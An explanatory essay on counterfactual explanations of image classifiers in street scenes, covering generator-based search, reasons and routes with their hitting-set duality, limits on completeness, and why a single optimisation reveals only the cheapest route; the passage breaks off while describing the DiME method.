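# Local counterfactual explanations in complex scenes, and whether they can reveal every way to change a model's output

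## What a counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "smiling" for a portrait or "the car can go left" for a view of a street. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and a person can learn very little from their millions of internal numbers about why a picture got its label. A counterfactual explanation is a copy of the picture with a slight but meaningful change, to which the same classifier gives a different label. By comparing the two pictures, a person can see something that the label depended on without examining the network's internal numbers.

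*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explains a classifier that takes the view from the front of a car and predicts whether the car may go left. For one photograph of a street, the classifier outputs "yes". The method produced an edited copy in which the cars parked on the left are closer, and the output changed to "no". The output also changed to "no" when the researchers restricted the search to a single yellow car, which the method moved to the left, and when they restricted it to the road surface, where the method added a double line. The original "yes" therefore depended on the left side being free of close cars and double lines. At least three edits reverse the decision for this photograph, but two were found by searches that a person had directed at one part of the scene, and the three pictures don't show how many other edits would work.

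Older explanations of a single decision were mostly saliency maps, which highlight the regions of the picture that influenced the output most. They don't show which property of a region mattered. In *STEEX*, Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has stopped. A saliency map can highlight the traffic light, but an engineer needs to know that the light's red colour was decisive. A counterfactual shows this by changing the light to green, which changes the output to "move forward". Zemni and colleagues make the harsher criticism that some saliency maps hardly depend on the classifier at all and merely trace the edges in the picture.

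### The definition and the objective

The idea goes back to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, a paper on automated decisions about people by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017). They wanted an explanation that a refused loan applicant could use without understanding the algorithm. In their example, an applicant who earns £30,000 a year is refused a loan but would have been offered one with an income of £45,000. In general, a counterfactual explanation states that the system returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned another score if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. Wachter and colleagues call the result the "closest possible world" in which the outcome differs, a phrase they borrow from philosophy.

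They did not expect that world to be unique. Several changes may lead to the outcome a person wants, and they thought a varied set of counterfactuals would often be more informative than the single closest one. They also noted that a decision depended on race if a counterfactual flips it by changing the applicant's race, but that a counterfactual that changes something else doesn't show whether race mattered, because each one covers only some of the things the decision depends on. Similarly, in a street scene, the edit with the parked cars is no evidence that the classifier ignores traffic lights.

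To find a counterfactual by computer, researchers turn the definition into a quantity to minimise. Write *M* for the classifier, *q* for the query image (the picture whose label someone wants explained), *y* for the target class (the label that the edit should produce) and *x* for a candidate image. The task is then to find the *x* that minimises

D(M(x), y) + λ · d(q, x)

The decision loss D is large when the classifier gives the target class a low probability, and it shrinks as that probability rises. Jacob and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the probability, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.9 reduces the loss from about 4.6 to about 0.1. The term d is the distance between the candidate and the query image, and the weight λ sets how much d counts relative to D. A high λ keeps the candidate close to the query image, but the candidate may never cross into the target class, while a low λ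 lets nearly every search succeed but makes the edits more extensive. Wachter and colleagues put the weight on the decision term instead and raised it step by step until the output was close enough to the target, which has the same effect as lowering λ.

The choice of distance function d affects which counterfactual is found. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year marks from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then asked what would have to change for the prediction to equal the overall average. One student had a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39.0. With plain squared distance, the counterfactual cut the grade average to 1.5 and left the exam score almost unchanged at 38.4. Grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even a large drop in grades counted as a short distance. When the researchers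 adjusted each variable for its spread in the data, the counterfactual for the same student had a grade average of 3.0 and an exam score of 34.0. They preferred a sum of absolute differences, which tends to change a few variables and leave the rest untouched.

### Why the search runs inside a generator

The most direct way to apply the formula to a picture is to let *x* range over all possible pixel values. Such searches do flip the output, but typically through a faint pattern that no person can see. The result is an adversarial example, a minimal change that carries no meaning. Wachter and colleagues saw this difficulty from the start, and described a well-known attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its class as "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, went further and argued that counterfactuals and adversarial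 examples are formally equivalent, so that what makes one of them an explanation must be what the change means to a person. Since the formula doesn't refer to meaning, meaning has to come in through a restriction on which images count as candidates.

One early restriction was to allow only changes copied from real photographs. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) took a second image that the classifier already put in the target class and looked for regions to copy from it into the query image until the output changed. But as Jacob and colleagues object, the composite is not a natural image, and it is hard to interpret when the two photographs differ in many ways.

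Most later methods use a generator, which is a second network that has learned from many photographs to produce realistic pictures. Its input is a list of numbers, the latent code, and each code yields one picture. Write *G* for the generator, *z* for a latent code and *z₀* for the code that reproduces the query image. The quantity to minimise becomes

D(M(G(z)), y) + λ · d(z₀, z)

The search now adjusts the code and keeps the weights of both networks fixed. Every candidate is an image the generator can produce, which excludes most of the invisible patterns. The code is also far shorter than the list of pixels, and its numbers tend to correspond to larger features of a scene, so a small change to the code is more likely to produce a difference that a person would notice and could name. This protection is incomplete because, as Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues point out in *Generative Models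 for Counterfactual Explanations*, the search can push the code outside the range on which the generator learned to work. The explanations also omit any change the generator cannot produce, however strongly the classifier responds to it.

The formula assumes that *z₀* is known. Finding it is called inversion, and it is hard for some kinds of generator. Zemni and colleagues used a network to make a first guess at the code, then refined it until the redrawn picture resembled the original. The classifier must also give the redrawn picture the same label as the photograph. If a traffic light vanishes in the redrawing and the label changes, the search starts from a different scene from the one being explained.

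Kirilenko and colleagues sort the methods into three families by the generator they use: variational autoencoders, which learn to compress pictures into codes and reconstruct the pictures from those codes; generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce pictures that a second network, trained to detect generated pictures, classifies as real; and diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise in many small steps. Methods that use diffusion models have the same aim, but they often differ somewhat from the formula above because the classifier's output guides the noise removal during the process.

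### Two meanings of "local"

Writers often call counterfactual explanations local, but the word has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Usually it means that the explanation concerns one input. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao et al., 2025) uses it this way to distinguish local explanations, which cover a single sample, from semi-local ones, which cover a class, and global ones, which cover the model's whole decision logic. A counterfactual for one photograph is local in this sense, however large the edit.

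"Local" can also describe the edit, meaning that the new image lies near the old one. The explanation therefore reveals only the nearby part of the decision boundary, the border between inputs that the classifier labels differently. Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024) use both meanings in *GIFT*. They call counterfactuals "inherently local" because each is about one instance, and they also write that counterfactual methods reveal the boundary locally.

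Whether an edit is specific to one image is separate from how much it changes that image. Adding a lorry to an empty street edits one image but replaces a large part of it. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes a single direction in latent space, one fixed way of shifting an image's latent code, that yields counterfactuals for a whole dataset. Such a direction is not tied to one input, even where it changes each picture only slightly.

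This difference matters for completeness. An explanation of one decision can list every change that would reverse it, though the list would be long. A search that stays close to the query image cannot find changes that require a large edit. So when someone says that a method misses possibilities "because it is local", the reason can only be that it stays close to the query image. A global explanation, which describes how the classifier behaves over a whole range of inputs, does not by itself supply the missing changes. It may establish that the classifier generally responds to red lights without establishing which edits would reverse the decision on a particular street.

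### What makes a scene complex

For some years, researchers tested counterfactual methods mainly on portraits and other pictures of one centred object. Street scenes are harder, partly because the pictures are larger, but also because they contain many objects, some of them tiny. A traffic light may occupy only a few dozen pixels and still determine the decision. An object's position can also matter as much as its type. Driving decisions also have several causes. Zemni and colleagues write that they normally have to take into account, among other things, the positions of all other road users, the layout and markings of the road, lights, signs and visibility.

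One decision therefore probably has many counterfactuals. Jacob and colleagues make this point about a driving classifier, for which one might change the colour of the lights, the road markings or the visibility, add pedestrians or new traffic lights, or put an obstacle where a car was. They accepted that their method would show only some of these. They argued that even a complete list would leave the user to pick out the relevant entries, and they chose to narrow the search by keeping the layout of the scene fixed. This is a fair point about convenience, but it carries less weight for a safety engineer, because the change that matters may be one that nobody thought to look for.

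This research often uses a few datasets. BDD100K contains 100,000 varied driving scenes, and its extension BDD-OIA adds about 20,000 scenes labelled with whether the car could move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. One picture can be labelled both "stop" and "move forward" because the labels record which actions were possible, not which one the driver took. CLEVR contains computer-generated scenes of simple solids in different colours and materials. CelebA contains 200,000 portraits labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as "smiling" or "young".

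With CLEVR, a researcher can build a classifier around a known rule, such as whether the picture contains a red metal object, and then check whether the explanations reveal that rule, as Zablocki and colleagues do. Classifiers of real street photographs usually have no known rule to check against, so a list of counterfactuals can look complete without anyone being able to confirm that it is.

### What the usual scores measure

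Kirilenko and colleagues list validity, proximity and plausibility among the conditions for a good counterfactual. The output should change as intended (validity), the image should stay similar to the query image (proximity), and the change should make sense (plausibility). Three common scores roughly correspond to these conditions. The success rate is the share of query images for which the method produces an image that the classifier assigns to the target class. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares the edited image with the query image using a neural network's internal features, and a lower value means the two look more alike. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, also using a network's features, and a lower value indicates more realistic images.

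The scores depend on one another through the weight λ. Zemni and colleagues ran their own method and STEEX at several weights on the four BDD-OIA labels and got success rates from 44 to 100 per cent. They concluded from the high end of that range that the methods would propose an explanation in almost any situation, a claim about getting one explanation per image.

None of the three scores counts routes. A route is a set of changes to the scene that flips the decision, where no smaller part of the set would flip it. Imagine a classifier that outputs "can move forward" only if the light is green, the crossing is empty and the car in front is far away. A photograph that meets all these conditions has at least three routes to the opposite output. A method that turned the light red every time would have a success rate of 100 per cent. Its LPIPS would be excellent because it repaints only a few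 pixels, and the edit would barely affect its FID. Yet it would never show that putting a pedestrian on the crossing or moving the car in front closer also changes the output.

A method that found all three ways to change the output could not have a higher success rate than one that only recolours things, and it would probably do worse on LPIPS. Zemni and colleagues note that LPIPS gives disproportionate weight to structural changes. Moving a car and adding a pedestrian are both structural, so ranking methods by closeness to the query image tends to favour the one that only recolours.

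## What "all the ways to change the output" could mean

How much a method misses by only recolouring the traffic light depends on what counts as a way to change the output. "All the ways" could mean any of four things: every image that flips the decision, every kind of change that flips it for one image, every kind of change that flips it for a class of images, or the classifier's full decision rule.

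Nobody could list every image that changes the output. Suppose the classifier outputs "stop" for an edited picture by a clear margin. Its score changes gradually as the latent code changes, so every code close enough to this one also yields a picture classified as "stop". Because latent codes consist of real numbers, there are uncountably many such codes. Stored pictures use a fixed set of pixel values, so their number is finite, but it is still far too large to list. At 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, there are 256 to the power of 196,608 possible pictures. Most of those that flip the decision would also be near-duplicates, such as pictures with the same pedestrian a centimetre further to the left.

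Routes avoid the repetition because they group images by what has changed. With n yes/no factors there are 2ⁿ − 1 ways to pick at least one factor to change, so an image has at most that many routes, and they can all be listed. The list covers only the chosen factors, so it will leave out snow on the road if nobody thought to include it. The list also depends on what counts as changing a factor. An added pedestrian might flip the output in the middle of the crossing but not at the kerb, so someone has to decide whether one pedestrian who flips the output is enough to make "add a pedestrian" a route.

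The full decision rule gives the output for every combination of factors, so anyone who has it can work out the routes for every image. But such a rule exists only if the listed factors fully determine the output. Two streets may have the same lights, pedestrians and traffic but get different outputs because of an unlisted shadow. The routes for one image are a more modest request, since everything unlisted stays as it was. "Every route for a class of images" covers two different requests, which are easier to separate with an example.

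### A toy scene

For example, a classifier might respond to four yes/no factors: R (the light is red), P (a pedestrian is on the crossing), C (the car ahead is close) and B (that car's brake lights are on). It outputs Stop if R is true, P is true, or C and B are both true, and Go otherwise. Only three of the 16 combinations give Go: nothing true, only C true, and only B true.

On a street where only C is true, the output is Go, and there are three routes to Stop: {R}, {P} and {B}. Of the 15 possible sets of changes, 13 lead to Stop, but ten of those include a change that isn't needed. The two that fail are {C}, which moves the car away, and {C, B}, which moves it away and switches on its brake lights. Since {B} alone leads to Stop, the second failure shows that an extra change can undo a route.

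When R and P are true and the other two factors are false, the output is Stop, and the only route to Go is {R, P}. A search that changes one factor at a time finds no route, and a person who sees the light turn green without affecting the output might conclude that the classifier ignores lights. When R, C and B are true, there are two routes to Go, {R, C} and {R, B}. Changing all three also gives Go, but only one of C and B needs to change.

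For scenes with the output Go, "every route" can mean every change that works in at least one of them: {R}, {P}, {B}, {C} and {C, B}. It can also mean only the changes that work in all of them, which are {R} and {P}, because {B} works only where the car is close and {C} only where its brake lights are already on. No change works in every scene with the output Stop, because the light has to change if a red light is the only hazard but has to stay as it is if the only hazard is a pedestrian.

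A complete list of routes for one image may or may not reveal the whole rule. In the empty street, where every factor is false, the routes {R}, {P} and {C, B} do reveal it, but only because these factors can push the output in just one direction, towards Stop. Suppose there is a fifth factor, a police officer who waves cars through red lights, and the classifier outputs Go when the officer is there and red is the only hazard. In the empty street, the officer changes nothing and appears in no route. The list is therefore complete for that image but leaves out part of the rule.

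Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, define an explanation of an image in almost the same way as a route. They divide the picture into segments and look for an irreducible set, meaning one with no superfluous segment, whose removal changes the class. In one of their examples, removing a few segments from a picture of a warplane changes the class to "wing". Many such sets may exist for one picture, but their search stops at the first step that finds any, and returns only the sets of that size found in that step. With the same stopping rule, a search in the empty toy street would return {R} and {P} and never reach {C, B}. Their method also only removes segments, while on a street the decisive change may be the addition of a pedestrian. For most image classifiers, the search may return a set with a superfluous segment, so Vermeire and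 Martens suggest also checking all its subsets. For a set of k changes, that means checking 2ᵏ − 2 smaller non-empty sets.

### Reasons for a decision and ways to change it

Researchers who explain classifiers by logic have studied the same lists for about a decade, mostly on models small enough to write down as formulas. To explain why a model gave an output, they look for a minimal part of the input that guarantees that output, whatever values the rest takes. We call that part a reason. To explain why the model didn't give another output, they look for a minimal set of features that can change the output while all others stay fixed. When every feature has just two values, such a set is the same as a route.

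Papers use different and sometimes conflicting names for reasons and routes. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) uses "abductive" for reasons and "contrastive" for routes. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) calls reasons "sufficient reasons" and routes "necessary reasons". The name "necessary reasons" fits because at least one feature in a route must keep its value, or the decision may change.

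Ignatiev and colleagues proved that each list determines the other. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them, and it is minimal if dropping any member would make this false. Their theorem is that the reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the routes, and the routes are the minimal hitting sets of the reasons. They derive it from older work on fault diagnosis, but there is also a short direct argument. If a reason had no factor in common with some route, one could change every factor in the route, which would flip the output, while leaving the reason intact, which would guarantee the same output. This is a contradiction, so every reason must share a factor with every route. Conversely, if one holds fixed any set of factors that shares a member with every route, the changes that remain possible contain no complete route, so the fixed values guarantee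 the output.

| What is true in the street | Output | Reasons for the output | Routes to the other output |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Go | {R, P, B} | {R}, {P}, {B} |
| R, P | Stop | {R}, {P} | {R, P} |
| R, C, B | Stop | {R}, {C, B} | {R, C}, {R, B} |
| R, P, C, B | Stop | {R}, {P}, {C, B} | {R, P, C}, {R, P, B} |

In the table, a factor in a reason keeps the value it has in that street. In the top row, the output "Go" has only one reason, which is that the light is not red, the crossing is empty and the brake lights are off.

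The theorem applies when any different output will do, but not when the output must change to one chosen class among several. Ignatiev and colleagues also adapt their search to find changes that lead to a chosen class. The restriction makes no difference when each label is a yes or a no, as with "the car can go left".

Duality also makes it possible to know that a list is complete. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026), which explains simple machines that read a word letter by letter and accept or reject it, builds both lists at once. The same procedure works on the toy street scene with R, C and B true. It starts with no values fixed and checks whether Stop is guaranteed. It isn't, and a solver that can reason about the rule finds a route, say {R, C}. Any reason must hit that route, so the procedure next fixes R alone. That guarantees Stop, so {R} is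 a reason. Fixing C alone does not guarantee Stop, and the solver finds another route, {R, B}. A further reason must hit both routes without containing R, which leaves {C, B}, and fixing those two does guarantee Stop. After these four checks, every minimal hitting set of the two known routes is on the list of reasons, which proves that both lists are complete.

Each of those questions concerns all values of the unfixed factors at once, so the solver needs access to the classifier's inner workings. Finding the smallest hitting set is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), which applies the duality to neural networks, says that modern solvers can nevertheless solve the problem in practice. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) calls it a misconception that such hardness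 rules out large problems, noting that solvers routinely decide logical formulas with millions of variables.

There is some evidence for this on real data. Ignatiev and colleagues listed every reason and every route for every instance in six public data tables on subjects such as loans, reoffending and spam. Each classifier had 50 small decision trees per class. The average number of routes per instance ranged from 2.0 in the Lending table to 66.8 in the German credit table, and a complete enumeration took 0.1 to 17 seconds on average. Most routes were short, with averages between 1.4 and 3.6 features. So a complete list is attainable for models of this size, and even an ordinary credit decision can have dozens of routes. But the features in these routes are named table columns, which a street photograph doesn't have.

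### What "global" adds, and which properties conflict

Researchers have extended reasons and routes from one input to the whole classifier, but they don't all mean the same thing by "global". *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines a global sufficient reason as a set of features that determines the output for every possible input. In the toy scene, only the full set of four factors does this, because the output depends on B when only C is true, and on C when only B is true. A global contrastive reason is a set of features that can be changed to alter the output for every input. {R, P, C} is one, because a red light turns any Go into Stop, and clearing all three hazards turns any Stop into Go. These definitions are so demanding that they provide little information about which change works on which street.

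A weaker version replaces "every" with a probability. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues, 2022) scores facial attributes by their necessity and sufficiency. An attribute's necessity is the probability that an image with the attribute and a positive output would lose that output if the attribute were removed. Its sufficiency is the probability that an image without the attribute and with a negative output would get a positive output if the attribute were added.

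If Stop is the positive output and all 16 toy streets are equally likely, a red light has a sufficiency of 1, because it turns all three Go streets into Stop. Its necessity is only 3/8, because in five of the eight streets with a red light, the output would still be Stop without it. A close car has a sufficiency of 1/2 and a necessity of 1/7. The 1/2 is an average over two streets. Moving the car closer changes the output in the street where its brake lights are on, but not in the one where they are off. The score is a useful description of a class of images, but it doesn't show that the effect depends on the brake lights.

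Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked which demands on an explanation method are compatible. They state nine properties, prove that seven combinations of them are impossible, and show that every combination not ruled out by these results or by a few simple implications has a method that satisfies it. They use "sufficient reason" to mean a reason sufficient for a different decision, not for the current one as Darwiche and Ji do.

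Two of the impossible combinations concern methods that give the same list of explanations to all inputs with the same output. Suppose such a method always returns at least one explanation and never returns an empty explanation. It cannot also use only values present in the input, because two inputs with the same output may have no values in common, and an explanation using only values present in both would have to be empty. It also cannot use only values absent from the input. The proof uses a classifier that outputs 1 when two yes/no features agree. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) get the same output and together contain every possible value of each feature, so no value is absent from both.

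The toy scene also shows that no method can always return an answer, propose only new values, and guarantee that those values produce a different output wherever they occur. In a street where only R is true, the new value is "light not red". It gives Go here, but it doesn't guarantee Go on a street with a pedestrian. To guarantee Go, the answer would also have to include the empty crossing, which isn't new because the crossing is already empty in this street.

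A further conflict arises when a factor has more than two values. If the light can be red, amber or green and only green gives Go, then "change the colour of the light" names the right factor but doesn't guarantee the result. Amgoud and Cooper prove that a method which names only what to change, and guarantees that any new value will work, must sometimes return nothing. They criticise contrastive explanations of the kind used by Ignatiev and colleagues because, outside special cases such as yes/no features, these explanations show that some change exists without specifying it, which Amgoud and Cooper consider useless to a person. For driving scenes, including the new value in the route solves this problem.

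All seven results allow a complete list of ways to change the output for one image. One of the methods that Amgoud and Cooper analyse returns exactly the changes that flip the decision with a minimal set of features, and it always returns at least one. The theorems do rule out a single list that is both faithful to each image and identical across a class.

### How many routes there can be

A complete list may exist but be too long to read. By definition, no route contains another, and Sperner's theorem, from 1928, gives the largest possible number of sets for which this holds.

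The bound follows from counting orders. Write the n factors in a row in every possible order, which gives n! rows. A route with k factors occupies the first k places in k!(n − k)! of these rows. No row can begin with two different routes, since one would then contain the other. The rows that belong to the different routes therefore never overlap, and their total is at most n!:

Σ k!(n − k)! ≤ n!

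The sum runs over all routes, where k is the number of factors in each route. Dividing by n! turns each term into 1/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k factors from n. C(n, k) is largest when k is n/2, rounded up or down if n is odd. Each route therefore adds at least 1/C(n, n/2) to a sum that cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most C(n, n/2) routes.

A classifier that outputs Stop when at least half of n possible hazards are present reaches the limit on a street with none, because every choice of n/2 hazards is then a route. The limit is 6 routes for the toy scene's four factors, 252 for 10 factors and 184,756 for 20. At ten seconds per edited picture, a person would need about 513 hours to go through the list for 20 factors.

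Long lists don't require such an artificial rule. As *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* points out, reasons that share no factors produce exponentially many routes. If a street has ten separate reasons to stop, each made of two conditions, like the close car with its brake lights on, a route to Go must break all ten. Changing either condition breaks a reason, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes.

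The type of classifier can limit the number of routes. For a decision tree, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) gives a fast way to find all the routes for one input. In essence, the method takes each leaf with the other output, collects the set of tests on the path to it that the input fails, and discards any set that contains another. There are therefore never more routes than leaves. No equally fast method is available for finding all the reasons.

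A long list can also have a short description. Darwiche and Ji use a single formula, the complete reason, to capture why an input got its output. In their example, a classifier admits an imaginary applicant, Luna, to an academic programme. She passed the entrance exam, has good grades and work experience, comes from a rich hometown and has applied before. The complete reason has four conditions: exam or grades; exam or experience; rich hometown; and earlier application, grades or experience. Changing everything in any one condition leads to rejection. Losing the rich hometown is enough on its own, so the formula shows, without any search, that the decision is biased.

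A decision may have exponentially many reasons while the formula that covers them stays compact, and a computer can derive that formula in linear time if the classifier is in a suitable form. Similarly, the rule "at least ten of twenty hazards" covers all 184,756 sets of ten hazards that would change the output for an empty street. Length is therefore a weaker objection to completeness than it first appears, at least where someone can obtain the formula.

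### What a tester who sees only outputs can rule out

Testers often can't analyze the classifier's internals. The company that made it may not disclose them, or the network may be too large for a solver. Testers can then only submit scenes and read the outputs, and the limits become much stricter.

Suppose the classifier outputs Go for the query image, and the tester wants to establish that there are no routes to Stop. There are 2ⁿ − 1 other combinations of factors. Even if the tester has tried all but one and got Go every time, the classifier could still output Stop for the last one, so the tester has to try that too. This may take 1,023 tests with 10 factors and 1,048,575 with 20. If only one combination of 20 factors gives Stop, a tester who tries a thousand different combinations at random has about a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

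This is the worst case, and knowledge about the classifier can improve it greatly. If every factor can push the output only towards Stop, the classifier is called monotone, and one test of the scene with every hazard present shows whether any route exists. Finding the routes is still hard. *A Query-Optimal Algorithm for Finding Counterfactuals* (2022) proves a lower bound on the number of tests needed to find just one nearest counterfactual for monotone models. The bound grows exponentially with the number of features that must change, and it also depends on the model's sensitivity, which is the largest number of features in any one input that would each flip the output if changed alone. If the sensitivity is up to 20 and the nearest counterfactual is five changes away, the paper's formula gives at most about a 6 per cent chance of finding one within 1,000 tests on the hardest such model.

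A tester can promise much more by limiting the number of changes in a route. With 20 yes/no factors there are 20 single changes, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so 1,350 tests find every route with up to three changes. This kind of completeness is well defined and feasible, provided that someone can make each edit reliably. It does not cover longer routes, and whether samples can be used to estimate what remains unseen is a separate statistical question.

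### Whether completeness is the right aim

One may object that people don't want complete explanations. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) emphasises that people ask why one thing happened and not another. Such a question excludes most of the possible answers. Amgoud and Cooper cite cognitive science research that found people generally prefer short explanations. Jacob and colleagues defend short lists for street scenes on similar grounds.

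This is a convincing objection to showing people every route, but a less convincing one to computing them all. A program can compute every route and show a person only two. Someone can then choose which two to show by a standard that others can inspect, which isn't possible when the search finds only two.

How useful a complete list is depends on what the explanation is for. A refused loan applicant needs one route that she can follow. The other 65 or so for a typical applicant in the German credit table would mostly waste her time, and some would be useless because, as Amgoud and Cooper note, features such as age can't be changed. Completeness still matters to her if the lender says that nothing she could do would help, because that is a claim about every route open to her, and a search that found none does not support it.

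Debugging can require more routes, though seldom all of them. Vermeire and Martens use single explanations to find out why a classifier got a picture wrong, which is enough when the fault is plain in that picture. Other faults show up only across many routes. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish real handwritten digits from fakes made by a generator, then collected the shortest routes for individual images, with pixels as the factors. For one real "6", many single pixels flipped the output, and a map showed that they were concentrated at the edge of the picture. The generator tended to leave a few grey pixels there, and the classifier had learned to detect this defect. One of those routes alone would have looked like a meaningless adversarial change. The map required all the single-pixel routes but not the longer ones.

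The objection largely fails for a safety audit, because an auditor usually wants to know whether a certain kind of route exists at all. Marques-Silva warns that unsound explanations could be catastrophic in safety-critical uses, and gives the example of an explanation that fits both a refused loan and an approved one. An auditor of the toy classifier might want to know whether a pedestrian on the crossing always produces Stop. By the hitting-set duality, this is the same as asking whether every route to Go from any street with a pedestrian on the crossing removes the pedestrian.

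The auditor only needs to know that there is no exception, and doesn't have to read those routes. A single counterfactual that keeps the pedestrian and gives Go would refute the claim, but no number of counterfactuals that remove the pedestrian would prove it. A solver with access to the rule can settle the claim with one query that checks whether P alone guarantees Stop. A tester who sees only outputs, and knows nothing else about the classifier, would have to try every combination that includes a pedestrian, which means 8 in the toy scene and 524,288 in a scene with 20 factors.

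## Why a search from one image finds one route

A real street scene has too many combinations of factors to try them all, and counterfactual methods for images don't attempt to. They run one optimisation from the query image and return the final image. The quantity being minimised mostly determines which route that image shows.

### The cheapest route hides the others

The argument rests on three premises.

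1. The search minimises a decision loss plus a weighted distance from the query image.
2. Once an edit has moved the picture well into the target class, the decision loss is about equally low whichever factors the edit changed.
3. The search returns a single picture.

If all three hold, the routes differ only in how much they change the image. The search returns the one that changes it least, and a reader can't tell from the resulting image that other routes exist.

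In the toy street example, the car ahead is close, its brake lights are off and there is no other hazard. The model outputs Go, and any one of three changes would make it output Stop. The assumed distances from the query image are 0.2 for switching on the brake lights, 0.3 for turning the traffic light red and 1.5 for adding a pedestrian, because adding an object changes far more of the picture than recolouring a lamp. The assumed probability of Stop is 0.01 for the query image and 0.9 after any of the three edits, so each edit lowers the decision loss from 4.61 to 0.11. With λ = 1, the totals are 0.31 for the brake lights, 0.41 for the red light and 1.61 for the pedestrian. All three are far below the unedited image's 4.61, and the search returns the brake-light edit because its total is the lowest.

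Changing λ doesn't make the search find the other routes. The pedestrian edit has a lower total than the unedited picture when λ is below 3, the red light edit when it is below 15, and the brake light edit when it is below 22.5. But the brake light edit has the lowest total of the three at every positive λ, so λ only determines whether the search finds that route or none.

The second premise is an idealisation, since a classifier may give Stop a higher probability with a pedestrian on the crossing than with brake lights ahead. This difference is seldom large enough to make the search choose the route with the greater distance. If the pedestrian raised the probability to 0.99 and the brake lights only to 0.9, adding the pedestrian would give a decision loss 0.095 lower but a distance 1.3 greater, so its total loss would be lower only if λ, the weight on distance, were below about 0.07. At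 such a low weight, extra changes add very little to the total loss, and the edit may well include the brake lights and the red light too.

Running the search on more photographs helps less than one might expect. In the toy rule, a red light and a pedestrian matter equally, because either one turns every Go street into Stop. But the red light is always the smaller edit, so the pedestrian would never appear, even in ten thousand explanations. In real photographs, edit sizes vary, and a distant pedestrian may sometimes be a smaller edit than a large traffic light nearby. Even so, how often a change appears is a poor guide to how much the classifier depends on it. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, write that if one trait matters most for a class, a varied set of explanations should change it most often. But a trait may also change often because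 it takes only a small edit, so frequency alone doesn't show that it matters most.

### Nearby optima and decisions with several causes

The argument so far has assumed a search that finds the lowest possible total. Most methods instead use gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the total fastest and stops when no small step lowers it further. The result is a local optimum, which is the best point in its neighbourhood but may be far from the best overall.

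Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Explanation Model for Image Classifiers using Class Association Embedding*, argue that this often happens to methods that explain one image at a time, including counterfactual ones. If a classifier's probability is drawn as a contour map over all possible images, the map may have many peaks, and the steepest slope at the query image may not lead towards the nearest point where the class changes. Their drawing of such a map illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is. They propose first learning the class-related features of a whole dataset, then moving each image along a planned path through them. They judge this method by how accurately it locates the features that mattered, not by how many routes it finds.

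A search can miss even the route with the smallest distance because of local optima. Suppose the toy classifier responds to a pedestrian only once the figure is complete enough to recognise. The first faint strokes of the figure then increase the distance without lowering the decision loss, so gradient descent removes them. But the brake lights can redden gradually, and each step makes Stop a little more probable. The search would return the brake lights even if adding the complete pedestrian increased the distance by only 0.1.

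Other decisions are hard to reverse because several things are each sufficient for them. Let r and p, both between 0 and 1, be the strength of the evidence for a red light and for a pedestrian, and let the classifier's score for Stop be

S = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − p)

The score S is high if either r or p is high. Its slope with respect to r, which a gradient method uses to estimate how much making the light less red would lower S, is 1 − p. The slope is 1 when the crossing is empty but only 0.05 when a pedestrian is clearly visible (p = 0.95), so a small change to the light has a twentieth of the effect. The same holds for removing the pedestrian while the light is red. When r and p are both 0.95, even removing the red light completely lowers S only from 0.9975 to 0.95, which is still a confident Stop.

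The only way to change the model's output for such a street scene is to change both factors, so the size of the edit is the sum of the two changes. A search may stall before it makes both. If it succeeds, the viewer still can't tell from the picture whether both changes were necessary, because an edit with one unnecessary change would look the same.

### How DiME, ACE and TIME make their edits

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie published three quite different methods for generating counterfactuals between 2022 and 2023. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) presents DiME, which they believe was the first method to use a diffusion model for this task. DiME adds noise to the query image until the fine detail is gone but the layout remains. It then removes the noise over 60 steps, steering each step towards the target class.

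The steering uses the classifier's gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel would have to change to make the target class more probable. That gradient is unreliable on noisy pictures, because the classifier learned from clean ones. At each step, therefore, DiME first completes a provisional clean picture from the current noisy one, and computes on it the loss

λ_c · L_class + λ_p · L_perc

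L_class falls as the target class becomes more probable, and L_perc measures how different the picture looks from the query image. A small third term penalises differences between pixels. The weights on these terms set the usual trade-off between changing the decision and staying close to the query image. The gradient of the loss shifts the next denoising step, and the process repeats until no noise remains. Since each provisional picture needs its own denoising run, averaging about 30 steps, one attempt takes roughly 1,800 passes through the diffusion model.

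DiME begins with a class weight λ_c of 8 and moves on to 10 and then 15 only if the output hasn't flipped. An edit that needs a higher weight can therefore be found only on images where every lower weight has failed.

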